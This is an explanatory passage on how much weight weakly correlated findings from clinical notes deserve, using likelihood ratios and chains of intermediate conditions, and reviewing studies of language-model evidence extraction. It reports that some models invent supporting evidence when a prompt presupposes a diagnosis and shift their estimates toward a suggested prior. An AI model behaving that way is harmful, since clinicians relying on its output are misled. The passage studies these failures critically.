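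A second example from Benish has four possible diseases, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. After a test result, the probabilities are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The probability of C has risen fourfold. Its odds relative to A have also risen fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, but its odds relative to B have risen eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1. The odds of A relative to B have doubled because B has become less likely, which matters to a clinician who has already ruled out C and D. But the probability of A has not changed, so a clinician who had asked only about A might call the result irrelevant.

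The craniopharyngioma example from the Boston study is one such case. The radiologists thought the patient's two resections, shunt and pituitary failure pointed to a tumour around the sella. The obvious alternative to craniopharyngioma there is a pituitary adenoma, which surgeons also remove and which can also cause pituitary failure.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of patients who come for a brain scan have had an operation for craniopharyngioma, 4% have had one for pituitary adenoma, and 95% have had neither tumour. The third column shows the share of each group whose notes contain a history like this patient's.

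| Group | Before the history | Share with such a history | After the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craniopharyngioma | 1% | 50% | 23% |
| Pituitary adenoma | 4% | 40% | 73% |
| Neither tumour | 95% | 0.1% | 4% |

The history's likelihood ratio for craniopharyngioma is 500 when the alternative is neither tumour, but only 1.25 when the alternative is adenoma. Given the history, it is very likely that the patient had a tumour near the pituitary, since the combined probability of the two tumours has risen from 5% to 96%. But adenoma was four times as likely as craniopharyngioma before the history was considered, and it is still more than three times as likely.

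If the clinician calculates a single likelihood ratio against everyone who has not had a craniopharyngioma, it is about 29. This figure combines the ratios for the two other groups, so it depends on how many of those patients have adenomas. It would be 500 in a clinic that sees no adenomas and 1.25 in one where every patient has had one tumour or the other. The clinician therefore has to specify the comparison group before giving a correct figure for the strength of this history.

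With the numbers above, a radiologist who knew nothing about the patient would learn a lot from the history. But a radiologist who asks about craniopharyngioma has probably already seen something near the sella. If they know that the patient has had one of these two tumours, the history raises the probability of craniopharyngioma only from 20% to 24%, so "weak correlation" seems a fair description.

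This conclusion depends on how often each tumour leads to such a history, and the Boston paper gives no figures. Removing a craniopharyngioma may damage the pituitary more often than removing an adenoma does. If the history were three times as common after craniopharyngioma as after adenoma, it would raise the probability of craniopharyngioma from 20% to 43%, and the radiologists' grade would look too low. Their explanation suggests they thought it was hard to distinguish the two tumours using this history, but nobody asked them to quantify this.

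The strength of a finding also depends on the query. If the clinician had asked for evidence of any tumour near the pituitary, the same line of notes would have been close to decisive. Similarly, an abnormality on an ordinary MRI scan can be good evidence for demyelination when the alternative is a healthy brain, but poor evidence when the alternative is glioma.

### Findings that repeat what the reader knows

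A finding adds nothing if the clinician has already taken it into account. For example, the tubing of a shunt is usually visible on a brain scan. A radiologist who suspects low pressure in the skull from that scan will normally have seen the shunt and taken it into account. A note that the patient has a shunt then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that radiologist, however strong the link between shunts and low pressure. The same note could be new information for an emergency physician who has not looked at the images.

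Repetition within the record has the same effect. Suppose a program finds the same illustrative risk factor, with its likelihood ratio of 1.54, in five notes. A reader who treated each mention as new evidence would raise 1.54 to the fifth power, and the resulting ratio of about 8.6 would raise a 5% probability to 31%. The correct probability is still 7.5%. Few clinicians would do this calculation, but a list of five items can look more persuasive than a list of one.

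Repetition is harder to notice when the wording changes. "Status post resection", "prior craniotomy" and "history of brain surgery" may all describe one operation. A finding can also be partly redundant, as when two blood tests tend to be high in the same patients. To handle this, a clinician needs the likelihood ratio of the second finding among patients who already have the first:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for finding A × ratio for finding B among patients with finding A

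If B only restates A, everyone with A has B, whether or not they have the disease, and the likelihood ratio for B given A is 1. People often use the ordinary ratio for B instead, which is correct only if A and B are unrelated both among people with the disease and among people without it. Balayla warns that nobody has validated likelihood ratios for use one after another. The formula is sound, but researchers seldom measure the ratio for B given A used in it, and a clinician who multiplies figures from separate studies is assuming that the findings do not overlap.

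Pepe and colleagues show how little a second finding can add, even when it isn't redundant with the first. CA-19-9 and CA-125 are substances in the blood whose levels tend to be raised in pancreatic cancer. CA-125 was still clearly associated with the cancer after adjusting for CA-19-9 (odds ratio 2.54). But when 5% of people without cancer were wrongly flagged, CA-19-9 alone detected 68% of the cancers, and the two together detected 71%.

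Hingorani found much the same when re-analysing a study that added a genetic score to ordinary risk factors for heart disease and stroke. The ordinary risk factors alone identified 60% of later cases and wrongly flagged 24% of other people. With the genetic score added, the figures were 61% and 23%. The score was weak to begin with, and because genetic scores can carry information that blood pressure and cholesterol do not, redundancy is probably not the main reason it added so little.

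Two findings together can also provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. Benish splits the information from a pair of tests into what the first provides on average and what the second adds once the first is known. The second test can add more in this way than it would provide alone. A shunt and a headache that comes on when the patient stands up might be such a pair. Either is common enough without low pressure, but a shunt that drains too much would explain both. For grading, this means that a finding has no fixed strength apart from the rest of the record. Whether several weak findings should change what a clinician does is a separate question that depends on the costs of testing and treatment.

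### Whether "weak correlation" is one property

The radiologists' label could therefore mean at least three things: the finding has a low likelihood ratio against patients in general, it doesn't separate the query diagnosis from its main rivals, or it repeats what the reader already knows. A motorcycle accident probably has a low likelihood ratio for air inside the skull. The craniopharyngioma history is weak because it fits another tumour nearly as well. The shunt probably has a low ratio too, and it may also be redundant for a radiologist looking at the scan.

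The rating scale used by Ahsan and colleagues suggests that the label does not follow the overall likelihood ratio. Its example of "very useful" evidence was hypertension (high blood pressure) for small vessel disease, and its example of "weak correlation" was a patient "in a flutter", presumably an abnormal heart rhythm, for intracranial haemorrhage. Hypertension is very common, which limits its likelihood ratio. At most 100% of patients with a disease can have a finding, so the ratio can't be greater than 1 divided by the share of other patients who have it. If half of the comparable patients without small vessel disease have hypertension, the ratio is at most 2. The craniopharyngioma history had a ratio of about 29 in the invented example, yet the radiologists gave that history the lower grade.

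The higher grade for hypertension may be defensible. Perhaps the radiologists had in mind a scan with damaged white matter and were choosing between small vessel disease and demyelination. Demyelinating disease often affects younger people, who are less likely to have high blood pressure. If only 10% of those patients had it, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio would be 10 instead of 2. Or perhaps the radiologists were grading how direct and well established the medical link is, since hypertension is a textbook cause of small vessel disease. In that case the grade only partly reflects how much the finding should change the probability. The published ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the radiologists were asked to rate relevance and nobody recorded the comparison each had in mind.

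The difference matters for checking the grades or reducing the amount of weak evidence. If a finding is weak because of a low likelihood ratio, researchers could check its grade by counting how often it appears in the records of patients with and without the condition. The result should hold for other patients from a similar population. A program could also rank findings by likelihood ratio and drop those with ratios close to 1. McInerney and colleagues ranked evidence in roughly this way, using the change in a model's predicted risk.

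Ranking findings by change in risk would not have helped with the craniopharyngioma history, which would rank near the top because it raised the probability from 1% to 23% in the example above. To identify the history as weak evidence, the program would need to be told that the clinician is choosing between craniopharyngioma and adenoma, but the Boston prompts had a place for only one diagnosis. Graders also need to be told which diagnoses to compare. A radiologist who compares craniopharyngioma with a healthy pituitary and another who compares it with adenoma could give the history different grades, and both could be right. Such differences may account for some of the disagreement that kappa counts as unreliability.

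A grader can't judge redundancy from the surfaced text alone, because redundancy depends on what else the clinician has seen, including the scan. A program could merge repeated mentions of a shunt with no medical knowledge beyond synonyms. It would have more trouble detecting that the radiologist has already seen the shunt on the scan, unless it could also read the scan or its report.

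## Why support weakens when a finding reaches the diagnosis through other conditions

In the motorcycle example, the head injury is an *intermediate condition*, an unstated condition that links a finding (the accident) to the diagnosis (pneumocephalus, or air inside the skull). An accident makes a head injury much more likely, and a head injury makes pneumocephalus much more likely, but the accident can be far weaker evidence of pneumocephalus than either link suggests.

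### The probability of the diagnosis after an accident

Let A stand for the accident, H for a head injury and P for pneumocephalus. A patient who has had an accident either has a head injury or does not, so the probability of pneumocephalus is the sum of two parts (the upright bar means "given"):

Pr(P | A) = Pr(H | A) × Pr(P | A and H) + Pr(not H | A) × Pr(P | A and not H)

This holds for any three conditions. It becomes simpler if the accident matters only through the head injury. In that case, a rider with a head injury is no more likely to have pneumocephalus than someone who hurt their head in another way, and a rider without a head injury is no more likely to have it than anyone else without one. Philosophers say that the head injury "screens off" the accident from the diagnosis. The formula is then:

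Pr(P | A) = Pr(H | A) × Pr(P | H) + Pr(not H | A) × Pr(P | not H)

In this invented example, 40% of patients who have just had a motorcycle accident have a head injury, compared with 5% of other patients. Pneumocephalus occurs in 5% of patients with a head injury and 0.1% of those without one.

| Per 1,000 patients | After an accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury | 400 | 50 |
| Head injury and pneumocephalus | 20 | 2.5 |
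| No head injury | 600 | 950 |
| Pneumocephalus without head injury | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| All pneumocephalus | 20.6 | 3.45 |

The accident makes a head injury 8 times as likely, and a head injury makes pneumocephalus 50 times as likely. But the accident makes pneumocephalus only about 6 times as likely (20.6 against 3.45, as multiples of the risk without a head injury). One reason is that 60% of the riders have no head injury, so their risk is no higher than that of other patients without one. Another is that some of the other patients have head injuries too, from falls for example, and these patients account for nearly three-quarters of the pneumocephalus in that group. These are ratios of risks, but the likelihood ratio is similar when few patients have had an accident. If 2% had, it would be about 5.5.

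As long as the accident affects the chance of pneumocephalus only through the head injury, the ratio for the whole chain can't be larger than the ratio for either link. Even if pneumocephalus never occurred without a head injury, the accident would make it only 8 times as likely.

The overall ratio can also be much smaller than the ratio for either link. Suppose a note records that a patient owns a motorcycle. Suppose also that 1% of owners who come to the hospital have just had a motorcycle accident, compared with 0.01% of other patients. Owners are then 100 times as likely to have had an accident, and an accident makes pneumocephalus 6 times as likely. Yet an owner's risk of pneumocephalus is only about 5% higher than a non-owner's, because 99% of these owners have not had an accident.

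Subtracting the risks instead of dividing them shows why long chains are so weak:

Pr(P | A) − Pr(P | not A) = [Pr(H | A) − Pr(H | not A)] × [Pr(P | H) − Pr(P | not H)]

For the accident, this is 0.35 × 0.049, or about 0.017, which is 17 extra cases per 1,000 patients. Neither bracket can be greater than 1, and in medicine both are usually much smaller. Each further step multiplies the result by another fraction.

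### What the accident adds after a scan

Before a scan, the rider's probability of pneumocephalus is about 2%. If the scan shows a head injury, the probability rises to 5%, the same as for anyone with a head injury. If the scan rules one out, the probability falls to 0.1%, the same as for anyone without one. Once the clinician knows whether the rider has a head injury, the accident provides no further evidence about pneumocephalus.

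A scan that shows air in the skull will often show a fracture too, so knowing about the accident probably added less for the Boston radiologists, who had to imagine a suspicious scan, than it would have for an emergency physician deciding whether to order one.

In practice, a head injury probably does not screen off the accident completely, because a crash at speed may break the base of the skull more often than a fall at home does. If 7% of head injuries from motorcycle accidents led to pneumocephalus instead of 5%, the accident would make pneumocephalus about 8.3 times as likely, and it would still matter after a scan had shown a head injury. But if the scan showed a fracture at the base of the skull, the speed of the crash would probably add little. How much the accident adds depends on how precisely the clinician knows the injury.

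An accident can also lead to pneumocephalus by routes other than head injury. When Ahsan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for risk factors, it also listed lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine to sample fluid) and spinal anaesthesia. An injured rider might have had either procedure in hospital, and a note of it would then be better evidence than a note of the accident.

### Committing to one interpretation

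The calculation requires a clinician to weight two possibilities, a head injury and no head injury, by their probabilities. Psychologists call this cascaded or hierarchical inference. People often simplify it by committing to a single interpretation of what caused the evidence, a tendency that Qiu, Luu and Stocker describe in *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*. They acknowledge that this seems irrational but argue that it can have advantages.

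Their tasks were much simpler than reading a medical record, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to clinicians. With the invented numbers, though, committing to either interpretation would cause a large error. A clinician who reads "motorcycle accident" and assumes a head injury would estimate the risk of pneumocephalus at 5%, more than twice the correct figure. Assuming no head injury, which is more likely, would give an estimate of 0.1%, about twenty times too low.

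A model's output might encourage the first error, because the clinician has asked for evidence of pneumocephalus and the accident makes sense as an answer only if the rider hurt their head.

### When support does not pass along a chain

The accident is weaker evidence than either of its links, but it still supports the diagnosis. In other chains, the support disappears or reverses. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives an example with a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1, and learning that a card is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But a heart cannot be a diamond, so learning that the card is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 0.

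The same thing can happen in medicine when the finding is a treatment. A shunt suggests hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and hydrocephalus suggests high pressure in the skull. But surgeons implant shunts to relieve that pressure. A hypothetical outpatient clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 with hydrocephalus, and 50 of those have a shunt. Pressure is high in 30 of the 50 hydrocephalus patients without a shunt, 1 of the 50 with a shunt, and 27 of the 900 other patients.

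In this invented clinic, 5.8% of all patients have high pressure, compared with 31% of those with hydrocephalus. Every patient with a shunt has hydrocephalus, but only 2% of patients with a shunt have high pressure, so a shunt counts against the diagnosis. A program that linked a shunt to hydrocephalus and hydrocephalus to high pressure would wrongly count the shunt as support for the diagnosis, even though both links are strong.

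Support does pass along a chain if the intermediate condition screens off the finding, as Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). This follows from the subtraction formula above. If the accident makes a head injury more likely, and a head injury makes pneumocephalus more likely, both brackets are positive and so is their product.

Roche showed that a less demanding condition is enough:

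Pr(P | A and H) ≥ Pr(P | H) and Pr(P | A and not H) ≥ Pr(P | not H)

Once the clinician knows whether the intermediate condition is present, the finding may still make the diagnosis more likely, but it must never make the diagnosis less likely. An accident that causes unusually severe head injuries meets this requirement. The shunt in the clinic fails it, because patients with both hydrocephalus and a shunt have high pressure far less often than hydrocephalus patients in general.

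In one of Roche's examples, a reliable witness reports that a neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Even if the witness is wrong about the make, the car is probably a sports car, since few people would mistake a family saloon for a Ferrari. Similarly, if a doctor notes a suspected skull fracture and is wrong, the patient is still more likely to have some other head injury.

Roche's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a finding may still support the diagnosis through a chain that fails it. To check a particular chain, a clinician can ask whether the finding would make the diagnosis less likely in a patient already known to have the intermediate condition. If the finding is a treatment for that condition, the answer is often yes.

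Clinical notes add another link, because a program has only a written statement that the patient had an accident. According to Roche, Shogenji argued that testimony usually meets the screening-off condition, which means that once we know whether an event happened, someone's report of it adds no further evidence. An exception is when the Dalai Lama says in Hindi that he lives in India. His statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi, even for a listener who already knows where he lives. Similarly, a neurosurgeon's note about a patient's diet is some evidence of a brain or spine problem, whatever the patient eats.

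Even when support passes along a chain, it may be too slight to matter. *Evidential Support, Transitivity, and Screening-Off* (2015) distinguishes evidence that raises a probability at all from evidence that raises it substantially. In the accident example, suppose a clinician counts evidence as substantial only if it makes a condition at least 7 times as likely. Both links meet this threshold, with increases of 8 and 50 times, but the whole chain produces an increase of only about 6 times.

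### The heart operations

The heart operations surfaced as evidence for suspected intracranial haemorrhage could be linked to it through anticoagulant use or poor heart function, but the surfaced text mentioned neither. However, anticoagulant use is usually recorded elsewhere in the notes, unlike a head injury after an accident, which may need a scan to detect.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of patients who have had several heart operations take anticoagulants, compared with 8% of other patients, and that a brain scan finds a haemorrhage in 6% of patients who take the drugs and 2% of those who don't. If the drugs are the only link between the operations and haemorrhage, the probability of haemorrhage is 3.6% for patients who have had the operations and about 2.3% for the others. Patients who have had the operations are 5 times as likely to take anticoagulants, but only about 1.6 times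 as likely to have a haemorrhage. Checking whether a patient takes the drugs would be more informative, because the probability would then be either 6% or 2%.

The probability is 6% if the medication list includes an anticoagulant and 2% if it does not. The 2% is slightly lower than the probability for patients who have had no heart operation, because some of those patients take anticoagulants. So the same history can precede a strong reason for concern or none, depending on the medication list. The radiologists had only the surfaced text, so they had to guess whether the patient was taking an anticoagulant.

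The type of operation also matters. Patients with a mechanical heart valve normally take anticoagulants for life, while those with a valve made from animal tissue often need them for only a few months. In one of Ahsan and colleagues' examples, the note listed a repeat coronary bypass and a bovine valve, but the model's summary mentioned only multiple heart surgeries. The summary was accurate, but it left out details that a clinician could have used to judge whether the patient was likely to be on anticoagulants.

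Checking the medication list would not make the operations completely redundant. Poor heart function is a separate intermediate condition, and a clinician would have to look for it in the heart tests. Medication lists can also be out of date, and a history of heart surgery is a reason to ask the patient about drugs the list may omit. But "weak correlation" was a fair grade for the operations alone, because the radiologists did not know the most important fact.

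### The shunt

When the shunt is surfaced as evidence of intracranial hypotension, or low pressure in the skull, the intermediate condition is over-drainage. Hornshøj Pedersen, Ammar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shunt-related cerebrospinal fluid overdrainage* that the most common cause is posture. When the patient stands up, the column of fluid in the tube adds about 10 millimetres of mercury or more to the pressure difference that drives the flow. The shunt may then drain between 1.5 and 3 millilitres a minute, far more than the brain produces.

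Doctors have known about this complication since the 1950s. Hornshøj Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 20% of adults with long-term shunts have symptoms of over-drainage. Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers have used 22 definitions. The 18 specialists on their panel agreed on a new definition for adults, which requires a headache that worsens when the patient is upright and eases when they lie down, a collection of fluid or blood between the brain and the skull that no injury explains, or both.

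A trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 gives more direct evidence of what an open shunt does. Surgeons implanted shunts in 99 older patients with enlarged fluid spaces in the brain but normal pressure. They set the valve open in about half and almost closed in the rest. After three months, according to Epocrates, 59% of patients with an open valve had headaches that depended on posture, compared with 28% of the others. Bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering occurred in 12% of the open-valve group and 2% of the others. Ooi (2026), in *A Randomized Trial of Shunting for Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, attributes both complications to over-drainage and says doctors managed most complications by adjusting the valve.

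A postural headache does not prove over-drainage, because more than a quarter of the patients whose valves were almost closed had such headaches too. *Efficacy and Safety of CSF Shunting for Idiopathic Normal Pressure Hydrocephalus* (Hafeez, Muzaffar and colleagues, 2026) combined this trial with two smaller ones, for 210 patients in total. Postural headaches were 1.61 times as common with a working shunt, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.95, so there may be no difference. The bleeding was 4.72 times as common, with an interval from 1.06 to 21.05, so a real increase is likely but its size is very uncertain.

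Over-drainage also differs slightly from low pressure. Hornshøj Pedersen and colleagues left low measured pressure out of their definition because measuring it is invasive and not every hospital can do it. They also left out "low intracranial pressure syndrome", which some earlier papers had described, because nobody on the panel knew the term. But the two conditions overlap heavily. *Differential Diagnosis of Cyclic Vomiting and Periodic Headaches in a Child* describes a classification with five types of over-drainage, the first of which is severe intracranial hypotension. *Shunt Overdrainage* notes that over-drainage may cause no symptoms for some time, and that the first symptom is usually a low-pressure headache.

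These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the evidence is. Suppose 10% to 20% of adults with shunts have symptomatic over-drainage at some point, but only a tenth of those have it at the time of a particular scan. Then 1% to 2% of shunted patients would have it at that time. If 0.1% of scanned patients without a shunt have low pressure (an invented figure), a shunt makes low pressure 10 to 20 times as likely. This is more than the sixfold increase from the motorcycle accident, and hard to reconcile with "weak correlation" if the grade refers to the likelihood ratio. The estimate assumes that every over-drained patient has low pressure, but the increase would still be 5- to 10-fold if only half did.

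The shunt is stronger evidence of low pressure than the motorcycle accident is of pneumocephalus, because the chain from finding to diagnosis is shorter. Over-drainage often already amounts to low pressure, whereas a head injury seldom leads to pneumocephalus. Over-drainage also requires a shunt, while many people have head injuries without a motorcycle accident. Patients without a shunt can still have low pressure from other causes, such as a lumbar puncture or a spinal fluid leak, but those are uncommon.

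The radiologists may have had a different comparison in mind. Shunts fail in other ways more often than they over-drain. *Neurosurgical CSF Diversion in Idiopathic Intracranial Hypertension* attributes the vast majority of complications to mechanical failure and infection. Up to 25% of shunts need revision within a year, and up to 85% within the patient's lifetime. A blocked shunt lets pressure build up. If a patient with a shunt comes to the emergency department with a headache, the shunt is therefore a reason to suspect both high and low pressure, so it does not help a radiologist choose between them.

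"Weak" was therefore a reasonable grade for a radiologist who already knew about the shunt from the scan and was deciding whether it drained too much or too little. It was probably too low for an emergency physician who did not know about the shunt and was comparing low pressure with ordinary causes of headache. A note that the headache eases when the patient lies down, or that a surgeon had recently adjusted the valve to drain more, would help both of them more than another mention of the shunt.

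## Why language models offer weak links

A language model may present a shunt as evidence of low pressure because the wording of the request leads it to, because the prompt leaves out the fact that would settle the question, or because the model gives the finding too much weight. Experiments have shown that wording can produce spurious evidence and that models can misjudge how much weight a finding deserves. The effect of missing information is inferred from the design of the Boston program. Most of the experiments counted wrong diagnoses or irrelevant evidence, so their implications for weakly correlated evidence are less certain.

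### A request that presupposes a risk

When the model answered "Yes", the Boston program asked it why the patient was at risk of the query diagnosis. The question set no minimum level of risk. Everyone is at some risk of a stroke, so any fact associated with a higher chance of stroke in some population is a truthful answer. Similarly, if a patient's notes contain nothing better, a motorcycle accident is a correct answer to the question about pneumocephalus.

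Ahsan and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking about conditions that patients did not have. They paired each of 40 randomly chosen notes with a random diagnosis code that was not among the patient's own. A single prompt that asked for the answer and the reasons together produced "No" for only 7.5% of the notes with Flan-T5 and 27.9% with Mistral-Instruct. (27.9% of 40 is not a whole number of notes, so the count behind that figure must have differed slightly.) The two-step prompt produced "No" for all 40 notes with both models.

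One of the single-prompt outputs concerned diabetes insipidus, a hormonal disorder that makes people pass large amounts of urine. The patient had a Swan-Ganz catheter, which doctors thread through the heart to measure pressures there. Flan-T5 wrongly described the catheter as measuring blood flow to the brain, linked high blood flow to diabetes insipidus, and ended with "yes". It had been prompted to think step by step, so its explanation came first. This order may favor "yes", because a model chooses each word based on the words before it, and the explanation had already begun to connect the catheter with the disease. That conjecture can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Instruct was prompted to answer "Yes" or "No" before explaining and still seldom answered "No".

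The team also tried few-shot prompting, which here meant including two worked examples in the prompt. One ended in "No" because there was no evidence of a future stroke, and the other ended in "Yes" because the patient had stopped taking a blood thinner. The prompt then gave the real note and asked why the patient was at risk. The model produced evidence for almost every diagnosis the patients did not have, including the feeding tube that could supposedly be pulled "into the brain". Ahsan and colleagues suspect that the prompt biased the model towards supporting the query diagnosis. When they instead asked for evidence and told the model to write "N/A" if there was none, it wrote "N/A" most of the time.

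The two-step prompt does not fully solve the problem. Forty correct refusals are compatible with a false-positive rate of several per cent, and even a rate of 1% would produce three or four false positives in a chart of 359 notes. Randomly drawn diagnoses are also easy to reject, while a radiologist's suspicions are usually plausible. In a larger run, Ahsan and colleagues took 150 pairs of patients and diagnoses from scan reports, using phrases such as "concerning for" to identify the diagnoses. The two-step prompt returned evidence for 84% to 91% of the pairs, depending on the model and the hospital. Some of those patients will have had the condition, but when the query is plausible, the model usually answers yes to the yes-or-no question for at least one note.

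These experiments showed that wording can make two small models from 2022 and 2023 produce unsupported evidence. They only suggest that wording also produces weak links, because nobody graded the outputs of the different prompts for weak correlation. The inference is still reasonable, because when a question doesn't allow the answer "there is no good reason", the most accurate answer left is a true but remote association.

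A request also shows the model that someone already suspects the diagnosis. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) measured a similar effect using intensive care records. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, estimate the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included an invented earlier estimate, with no reasons given. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, although the patient's measurements were the same. The effect was almost as large (24.5 points) when the model estimated the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

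Zeng and Zhang labelled the invented number as the model's own previous assessment, so the result may not carry over to a clinician's suspicion. They also did not ask the model to search for evidence. So it is only a conjecture that naming a diagnosis makes weak support for it look stronger. If it does, warning the model may not help much. In the same study, telling the model that its real earlier assessments could be inaccurate or outdated reduced their influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error.

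### Reading the record in pieces

Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct read text in 750-token pieces, each roughly a page long. The program passed nothing from one piece to the next, so neither model could use a fact from one piece to judge a finding in another.

The facts that would confirm or rule out what a weak link suggests are often in a different document. An admission note may record a motorcycle accident, while the report of the head scan is filed under radiology. A surgeon's letter may list several heart operations, while the anticoagulant appears only in the medication list of a discharge summary. If the model found both the operations and the anticoagulant, the program would show the clinician both, because it had no step for removing the operations once the drug was found.

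Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the length of the pieces and regrading the evidence. Both models read pieces of the same size, yet Mistral-Instruct surfaced fewer weak correlations, so the size of the pieces alone can't determine the rate. Ahsan and colleagues noticed that Mistral-Instruct often combined several reasons from across the text it was given, whereas Flan-T5 did not. This difference may also matter, because a model that treats each fact separately doesn't connect it to the deciding fact, even when both are in the same piece.

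Some hospitals now use tools that load a patient's whole timeline, which should reduce this problem. When the model assesses the heart operations, its prompt then at least includes the fact that the patient takes no anticoagulant. But a longer prompt also contains more findings that are loosely related, and it helps only if the model gives each one the right weight.

### How much weight models give a finding

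A *script concordance test* comes closest to having a model judge how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis. Medical schools use it to examine reasoning under uncertainty. The PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes how McCoy and colleagues (2025) adapted it for language models. In each of 750 questions, the model reads a short case and a new piece of information, then judges how the information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the appropriateness of a treatment or test. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the best of ten leading models scored 67.8%. The models generally matched first- or second-year medical students but did worse than senior residents and specialists. They treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

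Training may be partly responsible. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that some tuning methods meant to make models more helpful increased their overconfidence. Such tuning might also make a model more inclined to offer something when a clinician asks for evidence, but this is conjecture.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, looked more closely at which findings affect a model's choice of diagnosis. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Open-weight means that the developers publish the parameters for others to run. They split each case into separate findings, showed the model different combinations, and had it choose from a list of diagnoses. In the main dataset, DDXPlus, they used 500 cases with eight findings each, which gives 256 combinations per case.

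For each combination they calculated a margin, v, which is the log probability the model gave to one diagnosis minus the log probability it gave to the closest rival. They then measured interactions, the effects that findings have together beyond their separate effects. For two findings, A and B:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

Suppose the margin is −1 with neither finding, 0 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 3 with both. A alone adds 1 and B alone adds 1.5, so the margin with both would be 1.5 if their effects simply added. It is 3, so the interaction is 1.5.

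Five reviewers with doctoral training in medicine examined 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions came from a group of 20 in which the absence of something had increased support for a diagnosis. For example, "no recent travel" increased support for allergic sinusitis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves. The reviewers accepted the other nine. Of another 20 interactions involving the patient's background or history, they judged 18 valid and 2 questionable.

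Weakly correlated evidence would mostly fall into that background group, which includes past illnesses, exposures and other risk factors. The reviewers judged whether an interaction made clinical sense, so they could count a real but weak link as valid even if the model gave it far too much weight. Interactions in this group were uncommon, but their average effect was 4.55, compared with 2.29 for findings that straightforwardly supported the diagnosis. This suggests that history can affect these models' output a good deal. The audit had no standard for how large each effect should have been, so it doesn't show that the models gave history too much weight.

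The clearest example of evidence given too much weight was a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Family history is relevant to this diagnosis, but the line in the notes also contained the name of the disease. Removing the line reduced the margin for myasthenia gravis by 9.50 in one case with a Qwen model, which still ranked the disease first. In a case with BioMistral, the margin fell by 6.13, making the probability of this answer relative to its closest rival about 460 times smaller, and the disease dropped to second place. Liao and colleagues warn that margins are not calibrated probabilities of disease, but few clinicians would give one line of family history so much weight.

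The 11 invalid interactions come from a sample in which the researchers deliberately included suspicious ones, so they don't give an error rate. Only 2.5% of all the interactions measured in DDXPlus fell into the group in which a model appeared to misuse an absent finding. The method also produced some of the suspicious results. When the researchers replaced hidden findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them, every model had fewer suspicious interactions, and in one model the number per case fell from 0.61 to 0.14.

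### Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, had models decide when they had enough evidence. Their benchmark, MedEVM, consists of 1,050 published case reports. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and then about 26 findings from a case, one at a time. After each finding, it either waits for more or gives a final diagnosis. Three other language models marked the first point at which the findings left only one possible diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same point. On average, that point came at about the 21st finding.

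All nine open-weight models in the main experiments often answered at the wrong time. Depending on the model, they answered too early in 15.8% to 99.1% of cases. Lack of medical knowledge was not the main reason. When a model had not yet answered by the time the decisive finding arrived, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. When Feng and colleagues blocked answers until the decisive finding arrived, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

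A model that answers early treats findings as sufficient even though they also fit another diagnosis. A reader who took the resections and pituitary failure as proof of craniopharyngioma would make the same mistake. But the models did not always overrate the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of Kimi gave no answer in about a third of cases, even after seeing every finding.

Seven of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. With this mode on, all seven answered early more often, and accuracy fell in six. The table shows four of the seven, with accuracy calculated only for cases the model answered.

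| Model | Too early, reasoning off | Too early, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The researchers did not establish why. Writing an argument for a diagnosis may make a final answer the natural next step, much as in the Boston team's single prompt. A reasoning mode does not guarantee better judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient.

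#### Weak and strong misleading findings

In 318 cases, the researchers also added a finding that supported a wrong diagnosis. They wrote a weak and a strong version of each finding, matched for type and format. In one case, a man with hearing loss had a ball of fungus in his middle ear. The strong version of the added finding was a flat result on a test of the eardrum's movement, which supports a build-up of fluid instead. Such a finding is plausible and medically relevant, so it is closer to weakly correlated evidence than a random remark is.

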